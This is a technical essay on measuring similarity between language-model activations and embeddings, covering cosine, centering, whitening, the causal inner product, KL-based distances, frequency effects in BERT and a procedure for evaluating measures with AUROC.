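A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b). Multiplying w and b by a positive number s multiplies the neuron's output by s, and dividing its outgoing weights by s then leaves the network's output unchanged. Each neuron's scale is therefore arbitrary, but it affects the cosines between vectors of neuron activations. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can determine these scales, much as separate penalties did for users and items.

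Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes the scale factor s exactly. Standardization is therefore better suited to ReLU neurons than to the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary.

Smooth functions such as GELU don't allow this rescaling, because doubling the input doesn't double the output. The gated MLPs in Llama and similar models do allow it, because each neuron multiplies a non-linear function of one dot product by a second, plain dot product. We can rescale the second dot product by any non-zero number.

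Rescaling a neuron changes its activations and the weights that read them in opposite ways, which affects comparisons between a linear probe and a steering vector. Suppose a probe on two neurons has weights (1, 1), and the steering vector, the average difference between positive and negative examples, is also (1, 1). Tripling the first neuron's output changes the steering vector to (3, 1), while the equivalent probe becomes (1/3, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, but their dot product is still 2. In the RMSNorm residual stream, a rotation turns both vectors together, so their cosine doesn't change.

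### Output weights

Adding the same vector to every token's output weights changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The mean of the output weights is therefore arbitrary, which justifies subtracting it before computing cosine similarities.

In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.518 between a token's output weights and the mean over all tokens. This implies that the output weights of two random tokens have an average cosine of at least 0.518² ≈ 0.27. After centering, the average cosine with the mean was −0.005.

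They also checked whether centering preserves useful information. The final LayerNorm in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector β. The dot product of β with a token's output weights is therefore a constant part of that token's logit, making the token more or less likely in every context. When they divided the output weights by their norms without centering, these dot products became almost uncorrelated with their original values, but the correlation stayed strong when they centered the weights first.

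Centering the output weights doesn't fix the scale of each axis, because a factor can be moved between those weights and the final normalization step's gain, γ, without changing what the network computes. To get cosines that are the same in every equivalent RMSNorm model, one has to multiply each token's output weights elementwise by γ before centering.

Similarly, in a head without rotary encoding, adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the attention weights don't change.

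### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Instead of working out what is free at each site, one can use a measure that no invertible matrix affects. Whitening does this by multiplying the centered activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has a variance of 1. The Euclidean distance between whitened activations is the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones:

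d(a, b)² = (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)

Unlike standardization, whitening accounts for correlations between coordinates, because it uses the full covariance matrix Σ of the activations. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix M, Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and the two changes cancel in the dot product between whitened activations.

Cain recommends whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. His formula for Σ averages hhᵀ without subtracting the mean, but this makes little difference to the average cosine. After whitening with this Σ, the mean activation has a squared length below 1 and the activations have an average squared length of d, so random pairs have an average cosine of at most about 1/d.

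Whitening rests on the strong assumption that every direction deserves equal weight. In the Digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction nearly 50 times as much as the strongest. In the CIFAR-10 network, a ratio of only 20 changed 37% of nearest neighbours. If the weak directions contain noise, whitening amplifies it, just as standardization does. Cain confirmed that the whitened variances were equal but didn't test whether the whitened cosines matched meaning any better.

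The result also depends on the inputs used to compute Σ, and there must be many more inputs than coordinates. An invertible matrix can turn any n linearly independent vectors into any other n linearly independent vectors. So if the number of inputs, n, is no larger than the number of coordinates, d, a measure that stays the same under every invertible matrix can't distinguish one linearly independent set of activations from another. Kornblith and colleagues proved this for comparisons between networks, in earlier work cited by Yao and colleagues. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a few thousand inputs are too few.

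Whitening also removes real differences where rotations are the only transformations of the activations that the architecture allows without changing the network's function. In an RMSNorm model, changing the relative variances of directions in the residual stream changes the model's function, so those variances may be informative.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product is sensible for comparing concepts. They started from the model's output, where each logit is the dot product of a context vector λ (the final activation) with a token's output vector. The output probabilities don't change if we add the same vector to all output vectors, multiply them by any invertible matrix A, and multiply the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of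 Large Language Models*, 2026).

They required concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. The language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman are an example, since one can change either without the other. Their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, shows how they estimated the direction of a concept, by averaging the differences between the output vectors of paired words such as "king" and "queen". In practice, they computed the inner product of two output vectors u and v as

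uᵀ C⁻¹ v, where C is the covariance of all the output vectors in the vocabulary

This is whitening, with the vocabulary as the dataset. It assumes that statistical independence across the vocabulary is a good guide to which concepts can vary independently.

For two context vectors λ and λ′, the corresponding inner product is λᵀCλ′, which equals the covariance of their logits over the vocabulary. The causal version of cosine for two final activations is therefore the Pearson correlation between their logits. Two activations count as similar if they raise and lower the logits of the same tokens. Because every token counts equally, the score may mainly reflect tokens with negligible probability, which make up most of the vocabulary in any given context.

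The evidence for the causal inner product was that it made independent concepts nearly orthogonal. According to a summary by Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum, it did this in both LLaMA-2 and Gemma 2B, while the ordinary dot product did so only in LLaMA-2. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represented categories as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and tested their predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3.

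Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same orthogonality and polytopes "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". One reason is that unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening removes correlations that could have made them less so. Orthogonality between independent concepts is therefore weak evidence that the inner product is right. A better test would also check whether the inner product is clearly non-zero for related concepts.

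### Distance by effect on the output

The most direct way to avoid arbitrary coordinates is to compare what the model does with two activations. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two final activations are close if they lead to similar probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. They criticize the earlier causal approach for relying on differences between logits, because the same difference can change the probabilities a lot or hardly at all.

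Suppose a model has only two tokens, with output weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Moving the first coordinate of the activation from 0 to 1 changes the first token's probability from 50% to 88%, a KL divergence of 0.43. Moving it from 5 to 6 covers the same Euclidean distance, but the divergence is only 0.00005 because the probability was already above 99.99%. Moving the second coordinate doesn't change the probabilities.

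For a small change Δ in the final activation λ, the divergence is approximately

½ Δᵀ C(λ) Δ

where C(λ) is the covariance of the output vectors when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The causal inner product uses the same kind of covariance with equal weights. Because C(λ) depends on λ, no single rescaling of the space makes ordinary Euclidean distance correct everywhere.

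Their experiments test this geometry only indirectly, through steering. In Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, they moved activations toward a concept either in a straight line or along a path that accounts for C(λ). Both methods increased the concept's probability, but the second changed unrelated predictions less. When the model is nearly certain of a few tokens, C(λ) is close to zero in most directions and they can't invert it, so they added a small multiple of the identity matrix. This brings back some of the Euclidean geometry they wanted to avoid.

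KL divergence also changes if we swap the two activations, and it can violate the triangle inequality, so it can't simply replace Euclidean distance in a search index.

Park, Nief and colleagues leave intermediate layers as an open problem. *FishBack* (2026) applies the idea there by measuring how a change to the residual stream affects the next-token probabilities. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the intermediate one, the quadratic formula becomes

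½ Δᵀ Jᵀ C(λ) J Δ

This is accurate only for small changes, and the activations for two different inputs are usually far apart. To compare distant activations, one can replace one with the other, run the remaining layers and measure the divergence in the output, as Naihin and Stambler did when they swapped lengths and directions. Each comparison requires a partial run of the model, which takes far more computation than a cosine.

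Output-based distance is the same in every equivalent version of a model, but using it to compare content assumes that similar predictions mean similar content. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Hemingway's *A Moveable Feast* is set in" should both make "Paris" the likely next token. The output-based distance between their final activations would then be close to zero, although one prompt is about a building and the other about a book. Later tokens can still use that difference through attention, but a measure based only on the next token would not reflect it.

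## Testing whether a measure tracks shared meaning

Two prompts can lead a model to the same next token without having the same content, so the model's predictions are not enough to test whether a similarity score tracks shared meaning. Researchers have also checked scores against human ratings, labelled concepts and word associations. Human ratings test whether pairs that people call similar also have close activation vectors. Labelled concepts give a coarser test of whether texts that share a topic or a grammatical property lie closer together than texts that don't. The single-feature probes of sparse autoencoders were a test of this kind. Word associations record which words people, or the model itself, associate with each other.

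These standards can conflict. "Hot" and "cold" are strongly associated but have opposite meanings, and "coffee" and "cup" go together but aren't alike. Even two sets of human ratings can lead to different results for the same vectors. In Carrington and colleagues' tests, the GloVe vectors agreed much better with WordSim-353 than with SimLex-999, which separates similarity from association more strictly.

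### Cosine's early success with word counts

Cosine similarity became popular long before transformers, for comparing vectors that counted how often a word occurred in each context. In *From Frequency to Meaning*, a survey of such models, Turney and Pantel (2010) explain that cosine suits these vectors because it ignores their length. A frequent word has a long vector and a rare word a short one, even if the two are synonyms. Suppose "doctor" occurs 1,000 times near "hospital" and 500 times near "patient", and "physician" occurs 100 and 50 times. The Euclidean distance between (1000, 500) and (100, 50) is about 1,006, but their cosine is 1.

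In a 2007 comparison described in the survey, Bullinaria and Levy tested cosine against five distances, including Euclidean, on four word-similarity tasks, and cosine performed best overall. Rapp's system, also built on word counts, correctly answered 92.5% of the synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, who averaged 64.5%. That result shows that the counts contained a lot of information about meaning, but not how much the choice of measure contributed.

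Weeds and colleagues found that, even with word-count vectors, cosine tends to give frequent words higher scores than rare ones. Turney and Pantel concluded that the best measure depends on the task, how sparse the counts are, the frequencies of the words and any smoothing. Their argument for ignoring vector length applies less directly to activations, whose lengths depend on much more than how often a word occurs.

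### Frequent words get lower cosines in BERT

The frequency bias is reversed in BERT. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used about 5,400 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset. Each pair shares a word, and experts had labelled whether it has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. Zhou and colleagues averaged the word's activations over the last four layers of BERT-base for each use, then took the cosine of the two averages.

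The cosine between a word's BERT embeddings in two sentences fell as the word's frequency in BERT's training data rose. Frequency explained 13% of the variance in cosine when the word had the same meaning in both sentences and 14% when the meanings differed. The effect remained after controlling for the word's number of senses, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

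They used the training pairs to choose a cosine threshold of 0.8, above which a pair was judged to have the same meaning. This classified 66% of the development pairs correctly. But among the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts had labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, while only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. The threshold therefore wrongly rejected at least 29% of all pairs in that group.

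The threshold could explain much of this. Cosines fell with frequency for both kinds of pair, so same-meaning pairs may still score higher than different-meaning pairs among words of similar frequency. If so, a lower threshold for frequent words would recover many of the rejected pairs. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how well cosine ranks pairs within a frequency group, which would show whether this explanation is right.

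Zhou and colleagues' second dataset, SCWS, contains graded similarity ratings for pairs of words in context, including pairs of different words. Frequent words again had lower cosines than their ratings would predict. But adding frequency to a linear model that predicted the ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a linear correction can't solve the problem. Frequency also seems to account for little of the overall disagreement between cosine and the ratings, at least on this dataset.

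"Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words" examines whether frequent words have lower cosine similarities because their uses are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the activation vectors from ten uses of the word. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They give a geometric argument in two dimensions for how a larger ball can lower a word's cosines with other words, but concede that it doesn't explain why two uses of the same frequent word are less similar.

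Applying the earlier formula for a shared mean to a single word's activations suggests that the typical cosine between two uses of the word falls as the activations scatter more widely around their average. The exception is when the average vector also becomes longer to match.

Zhou and colleagues used raw activations and mentioned corrections such as centering or standardizing only as future work. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single coordinate accounted for 88% of the average cosine in one of BERT's late layers. If that coordinate varies with word frequency, it could produce part of the effect by itself.

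### Three vectors for the same sentence

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) raises a broader objection to cosine: it may miss the linguistic properties a vector encodes. Nastase and Merlo represented each sentence by three vectors from the same model: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that BERT-style models add to stand for the whole input, and the vector of a random token. If closeness reflects shared information, vectors with a high cosine should be about equally useful for recognizing linguistic properties.

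They trained linear probes on 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. One of them concerns agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these dogs" against "these dog":

| Model | Cosine of average and special token | Score, average | Score, special token | Score, random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fairly low | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.549 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.514 |
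| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.974 | 0.898 | 0.678 |
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.973 | 0.918 | 0.809 |

In Electra and DeBERTa, the average of the token vectors and the special-token vector are almost at right angles, yet probes trained on them do about equally well. In RoBERTa, the two vectors are close, but one probe does twice as well as the other. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the geometry of the space is a poor guide to the information that sentence vectors share.

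A simpler explanation for the near-zero cosines may be that the averages and the special-token vectors have large means that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the averages all have the form (10, 0, z) and the special-token vectors (0, 10, z), where z is 1 or −1 depending on some grammatical property. The two vectors for one sentence have a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01, but a probe that reads the third coordinate works equally well on both. Centering each type of vector on its own mean raises the cosine to 1. Consistent with this, a network that they trained to detect phrase structure from Electra's averages worked about as well on Electra's special-token vectors, so the two must encode that structure in much the same way.

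RoBERTa's low score is also suspicious. Its special-token vectors scored 0.336 on several of the agreement tasks, with almost no variation. If the scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, a probe that always gave the same answer to a balanced two-way question would get about 0.333. The probe may have failed to learn, perhaps because the differences between these vectors are small relative to their lengths.

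The experiment doesn't compare two sentences represented in the same way, which is what someone choosing a measure usually wants to do. It does illustrate a limitation of cosine, which adds up contributions from every direction, whereas a probe can use one direction and ignore the rest. If a property accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, reversing that property alone only lowers the cosine between the original and the changed vector from 1 to 0.98. A high cosine therefore doesn't rule out a difference in a particular property.

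### Splitting a cosine into readable parts

One way to see what two vectors share is to choose axes with recognizable meanings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, do this with independent component analysis (ICA). They center and whiten the vectors, then use ICA to rotate them so that the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. After dividing each vector by its norm, they multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The products add up to the cosine, as they would in any orthonormal coordinate system.

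For "ultraviolet" and "light" in GloVe, the cosine after whitening is 0.485. These axes contribute the most:

| Axis | "ultraviolet" | "light" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| Chemistry | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |

The spectrum axis contributes 61% of the cosine. "Light" also has a value of 0.230 on an axis for boxing, presumably because of the sport's weight classes, but that axis contributes only 0.014 because "ultraviolet" has little to do with boxing. Principal component axes give the same total of 0.485, since the two sets of coordinates differ only by a rotation, but the contributions are small and spread over many axes without a clear meaning.

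Yamagiwa and colleagues also derived how large a product two unrelated vectors would produce by chance. After a correction for testing 300 axes, only the spectrum and chemistry axes are significant at the usual 5% level for this pair, though an axis for function words such as "the" and "of" comes close. The team then applied ICA separately to GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia and matched more than 100 axes with common meanings across all five models.

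The method helps explain why a score is high. If most of a cosine comes from an axis for punctuation or function words, it is weak evidence of shared meaning. A person has to name each axis from its highest-scoring words, and some axes may have no good name. The breakdown also applies to the whitened cosine, which can differ a lot from the cosine of the original vectors.

### The model's own word associations

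Human ratings may be the wrong standard for testing what a model treats as similar. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of eight instruction-tuned models with each model's own choices. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the vocabulary consisted of 5,000 common nouns.

They collected the choices in two ways. In forced choice, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 rounds, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model produced five words for each noun, and they repeated this 126 times. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses. For the activations, they centered the vectors at each layer and took cosines. They then correlated the two kinds of similarity over 500,000 pairs of nouns, and did the same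 with three other sources of word similarity:

| Compared with the model's activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT activations | 0.11 |

Centered cosine reflects the model's behaviour, but how well depends greatly on how behaviour is measured. For the same activations, it has a correlation of 0.43 with one set of responses and 0.18 with the other. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse data. Free associations can be any word, so two related nouns may share few responses. A low correlation can therefore come from noisy behavioural data as well as from a bad similarity measure.

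Local agreement was weaker. On average, 20% of a noun's five nearest neighbours by cosine were also among its five nearest by forced choice, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 4,999 candidates.

The layer that agreed best with forced choice depended on how a noun's vector was obtained. When the noun appeared in a short prompt, such as a question about its meaning, agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the network. When the noun's activations were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, the peak moved to about 72%. Anyone claiming that "middle layers represent meaning best" therefore needs to say what text the model was reading.

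Agreement with forced choice was higher for frequent nouns (0.47 in the most frequent third) than for rarer ones (0.37 in the least frequent third). This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that frequent words have lower cosines, because low scores can still be in the right order.

The study used only cosine similarity, so its results can't show whether cosine is better than Euclidean distance. The high agreement between models doesn't prove shared meaning either, because all the models read the same prompts, and the correlation fell from about 0.8 with the short prompts to 0.57 with the averages over ordinary sentences.

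### A measure based on the order of coordinates

Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argues that cosine is too strict because it reaches 1 only when two vectors are proportional. His alternative, recos, reaches 1 whenever their coordinates are in the same order. If the dot product is positive, the formula is

recos(u, v) = u·v / (u↑·v↑)

where the arrow means sorting a vector's coordinates from smallest to largest. Sorting both vectors gives the largest dot product that any rearrangement of their coordinates could produce. For a negative dot product, one of the vectors is sorted the other way, and the denominator takes a positive sign.

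For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Both are already in increasing order, so sorting them leaves their dot product at 32, and recos is 32/32 = 1.

Ai compared recos with cosine similarity using 11 embedding models and seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. Recos scored higher than cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations of model and dataset, tied in five and scored lower in one. Its average score was 66.12, compared with 65.83 for cosine.

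Recos wins consistently, but its gain of 0.29 points is tiny. Ai reports a "large" effect size of 0.835, which reflects how regularly recos won, and a "negligible" one of 0.027, which compares the size of the gain with the large differences between models and datasets. The smaller one is more relevant to someone deciding whether to switch. The repairs that Parupudi tested gained 5 to 9 points in models with large outlier dimensions, but Ai didn't compare recos with those repairs.

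The size of the gain makes sense because recos is close to cosine when the coordinates of two vectors have similar distributions. Their sorted versions are then nearly proportional, so the denominator is close to ‖u‖‖v‖. Recos also doesn't remove the influence of a shared outlier dimension. The earlier vectors (10, 1, 2) and (10, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.952 and a recos of 0.971.

Ai writes that more sophisticated models benefit more, with the largest gains among general-purpose text embeddings. That group's lead depends on one model, a multilingual version of CLIP, which gained 0.96 points. The other four models in the group gained 0.19 points on average, slightly less than the 0.21 for older static word vectors. One of those four, listed as BGE, is designed to embed computer code, which probably explains its poor average of about 48.

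Recos also depends on the choice of axes. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 5) have a recos of 1 and a cosine of 0.96. If we rotate both clockwise by 25 degrees, the cosine stays the same but recos falls to 0.97. Ai acknowledges that it is unclear what coordinate order means when the axes have no meaning of their own. We can rotate the residual stream of an RMSNorm model and adjust the weights so that the model still computes the same function. Recos could therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

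The same experiments include a small test of whether length should count. Ai's third measure, decos, divides the dot product by the average of the two squared norms, which makes it equal to

1 − ‖u − v‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

One measure, unlike cosine, lowers the score when two vectors differ in length. It averaged 65.65, 0.18 points below cosine, so length mattered little for these embeddings.

### Using all three measures together

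If cosine, distance and dot product contain different information, a classifier given all three should do better than a classifier given only one. In *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?*, Nguy (2026) tested this while trying to predict whether a written policy applies to a proposed action. A sentence encoder turned each action and each policy, written as a short text, into a vector.

In one study of 936 action–policy pairs and three encoders, Euclidean distance was a workable measure of proximity, and cosine gave some information about whether an action agreed with a policy. The dot product was a misleading measure of how serious the consequences were. In a later study with two encoders, a classifier sorted 3,840 pairs per encoder into four relations, such as "aligned" and "opposed". Euclidean distance was the best single measure. Adding cosine and dot product raised macro-F1 by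 0.002 for one encoder and 0.006 for the other, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

The dot product divided by the cosine is the product of the two norms, and the squared distance plus twice the dot product is the sum of their squares. The three measures together therefore determine the angle and the two norms (though not which vector has which norm), and nothing else. Nguy used a linear classifier, which can't divide or square its inputs, so it may have missed some of that information.

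This is weak evidence for a general choice of measure. The texts were synthetic, and the labels described how policies apply to actions rather than shared meaning. The author has pending patent applications in the area, and the released materials don't allow a full replication. The result also concerns the final outputs of sentence encoders, and hidden activations with more varied norms might behave differently.

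In Nguy's later study, a control rule that looked only for shared words found all 2,880 relevant policies and cut the typical number of policies to check by 97.7%. His invented texts made this easy, but such a control is useful for any test of similarity because it shows how much a researcher could wrongly credit to a similarity measure when related texts share vocabulary.

### A procedure for testing a measure

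Because the results are mixed, the measures are worth testing on the model, layer and kind of text one plans to study. The test needs pairs of inputs with the same meaning and pairs with unrelated meanings.

Same-meaning pairs and unrelated pairs should differ as little as possible in anything but meaning. Paraphrases usually share words, so some same-meaning pairs should share few ("The shop closes at noon" and "The store shuts at twelve"), and some unrelated pairs should share many ("The shop closes at noon" and "The shop flooded at noon"). Taking activations at the same position in texts of similar length also helps, as does leaving out first tokens, whose vectors can be nearly identical whatever the text. If the comparison is between words, both sets should have the same mix of word frequencies, because a set with more frequent words may get lower cosines for that reason alone.

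A good baseline is to shuffle the partners, pairing the first text of each same-meaning pair with the second text of another. The shuffled pairs contain the same texts as the originals, so differences in norm, length or word frequency between individual texts can't separate the two sets. Shuffling doesn't control for shared words, so the test also needs unrelated pairs with overlapping vocabulary.

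Next, one computes cosine, Euclidean distance and dot product on the raw, centered and standardized activations, taking the means and standard deviations from a separate sample. This gives eight different scores, because centering doesn't change Euclidean distance. A count of shared words is a useful ninth score. For each score, one then measures how often a same-meaning pair comes out closer than an unrelated pair. For distances, closer means a smaller value.

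Suppose three same-meaning pairs and three unrelated pairs have these cosines:

| Pair | Raw cosine | Centered cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Same meaning | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Same meaning | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | 0.92 | 0.2 |

Comparing each same-meaning pair with each unrelated pair gives nine comparisons. The same-meaning pair has the higher raw cosine in eight of them, and in the ninth it scores 0.94 against 0.95 for the unrelated pair. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The measure separates the two kinds of pair fairly well, even though all six raw scores look high. The centered column assumes the idealized case described earlier, in which a shared mean gives random pairs an average cosine of 0.9. Centering doesn't change the order of the pairs in this case, so the AUROC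 is the same.

Six pairs are far too few for a conclusion. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the same-meaning pairs, and two of them give an AUROC of 8/9 or better, so a useless measure would do this well by chance 10% of the time. With 100 independent pairs of each kind, the AUROC of a useless measure would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Pairs that reuse the same texts are not independent, so they give less certainty than the same number of independent pairs.

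Finally, one repeats the test at every layer of interest. With 36 layers and eight scores, there are 288 results, and the best will be partly due to luck. To avoid this selection bias, one can choose the layer and measure using half of the texts and report the result on the other half. If graded human ratings are available, a rank correlation can replace the AUROC with no other changes to the procedure.

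### Why a threshold of 0.8 doesn't carry over

All six pairs in the example would pass a threshold of 0.8 by raw cosine and fail it by centered cosine, although both columns rank the pairs identically. A fixed threshold can also give different results at different layers when the shared mean differs in size. For the averaged GPT-2 activations that Adler and colleagues measured, the implied average cosine of random pairs was about 0.44 at the input and 0.92 after layer 12. In the idealized case, a pair with a centered cosine of 0.5 would score 0.72 at the input and 0.96 after layer 12. An unrelated pair, with a centered cosine of 0, would score 0.92 after layer 12 and pass the threshold.

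Thresholds transfer just as badly between models. Zhou and colleagues tuned a threshold of 0.8 for the average of BERT's last four layers and their mix of words, and even there it rejected too many pairs of frequent words. Parupudi found that pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2 and 0.572 in Qwen2.5-7B. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, at most 2% of GPT-2's random pairs could score 0.8 or less, so the threshold would accept almost all of them.

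Centering brings the average cosine similarity of random pairs near zero, but the spread still varies between layers and models because it depends on how many directions the activations actually use. A centered cosine of 0.3 can therefore be exceptional in one layer and common in another.

A percentile cutoff is easier to reuse across layers than a fixed score. One can score many unrelated pairs at a given layer and accept a new pair only if it scores higher than 99% of them. About 1% of new unrelated pairs will then be accepted as false matches, provided they come from similar text. This rate has to suit the task, since a search through 10,000 unrelated sentences would return about 100 false matches.
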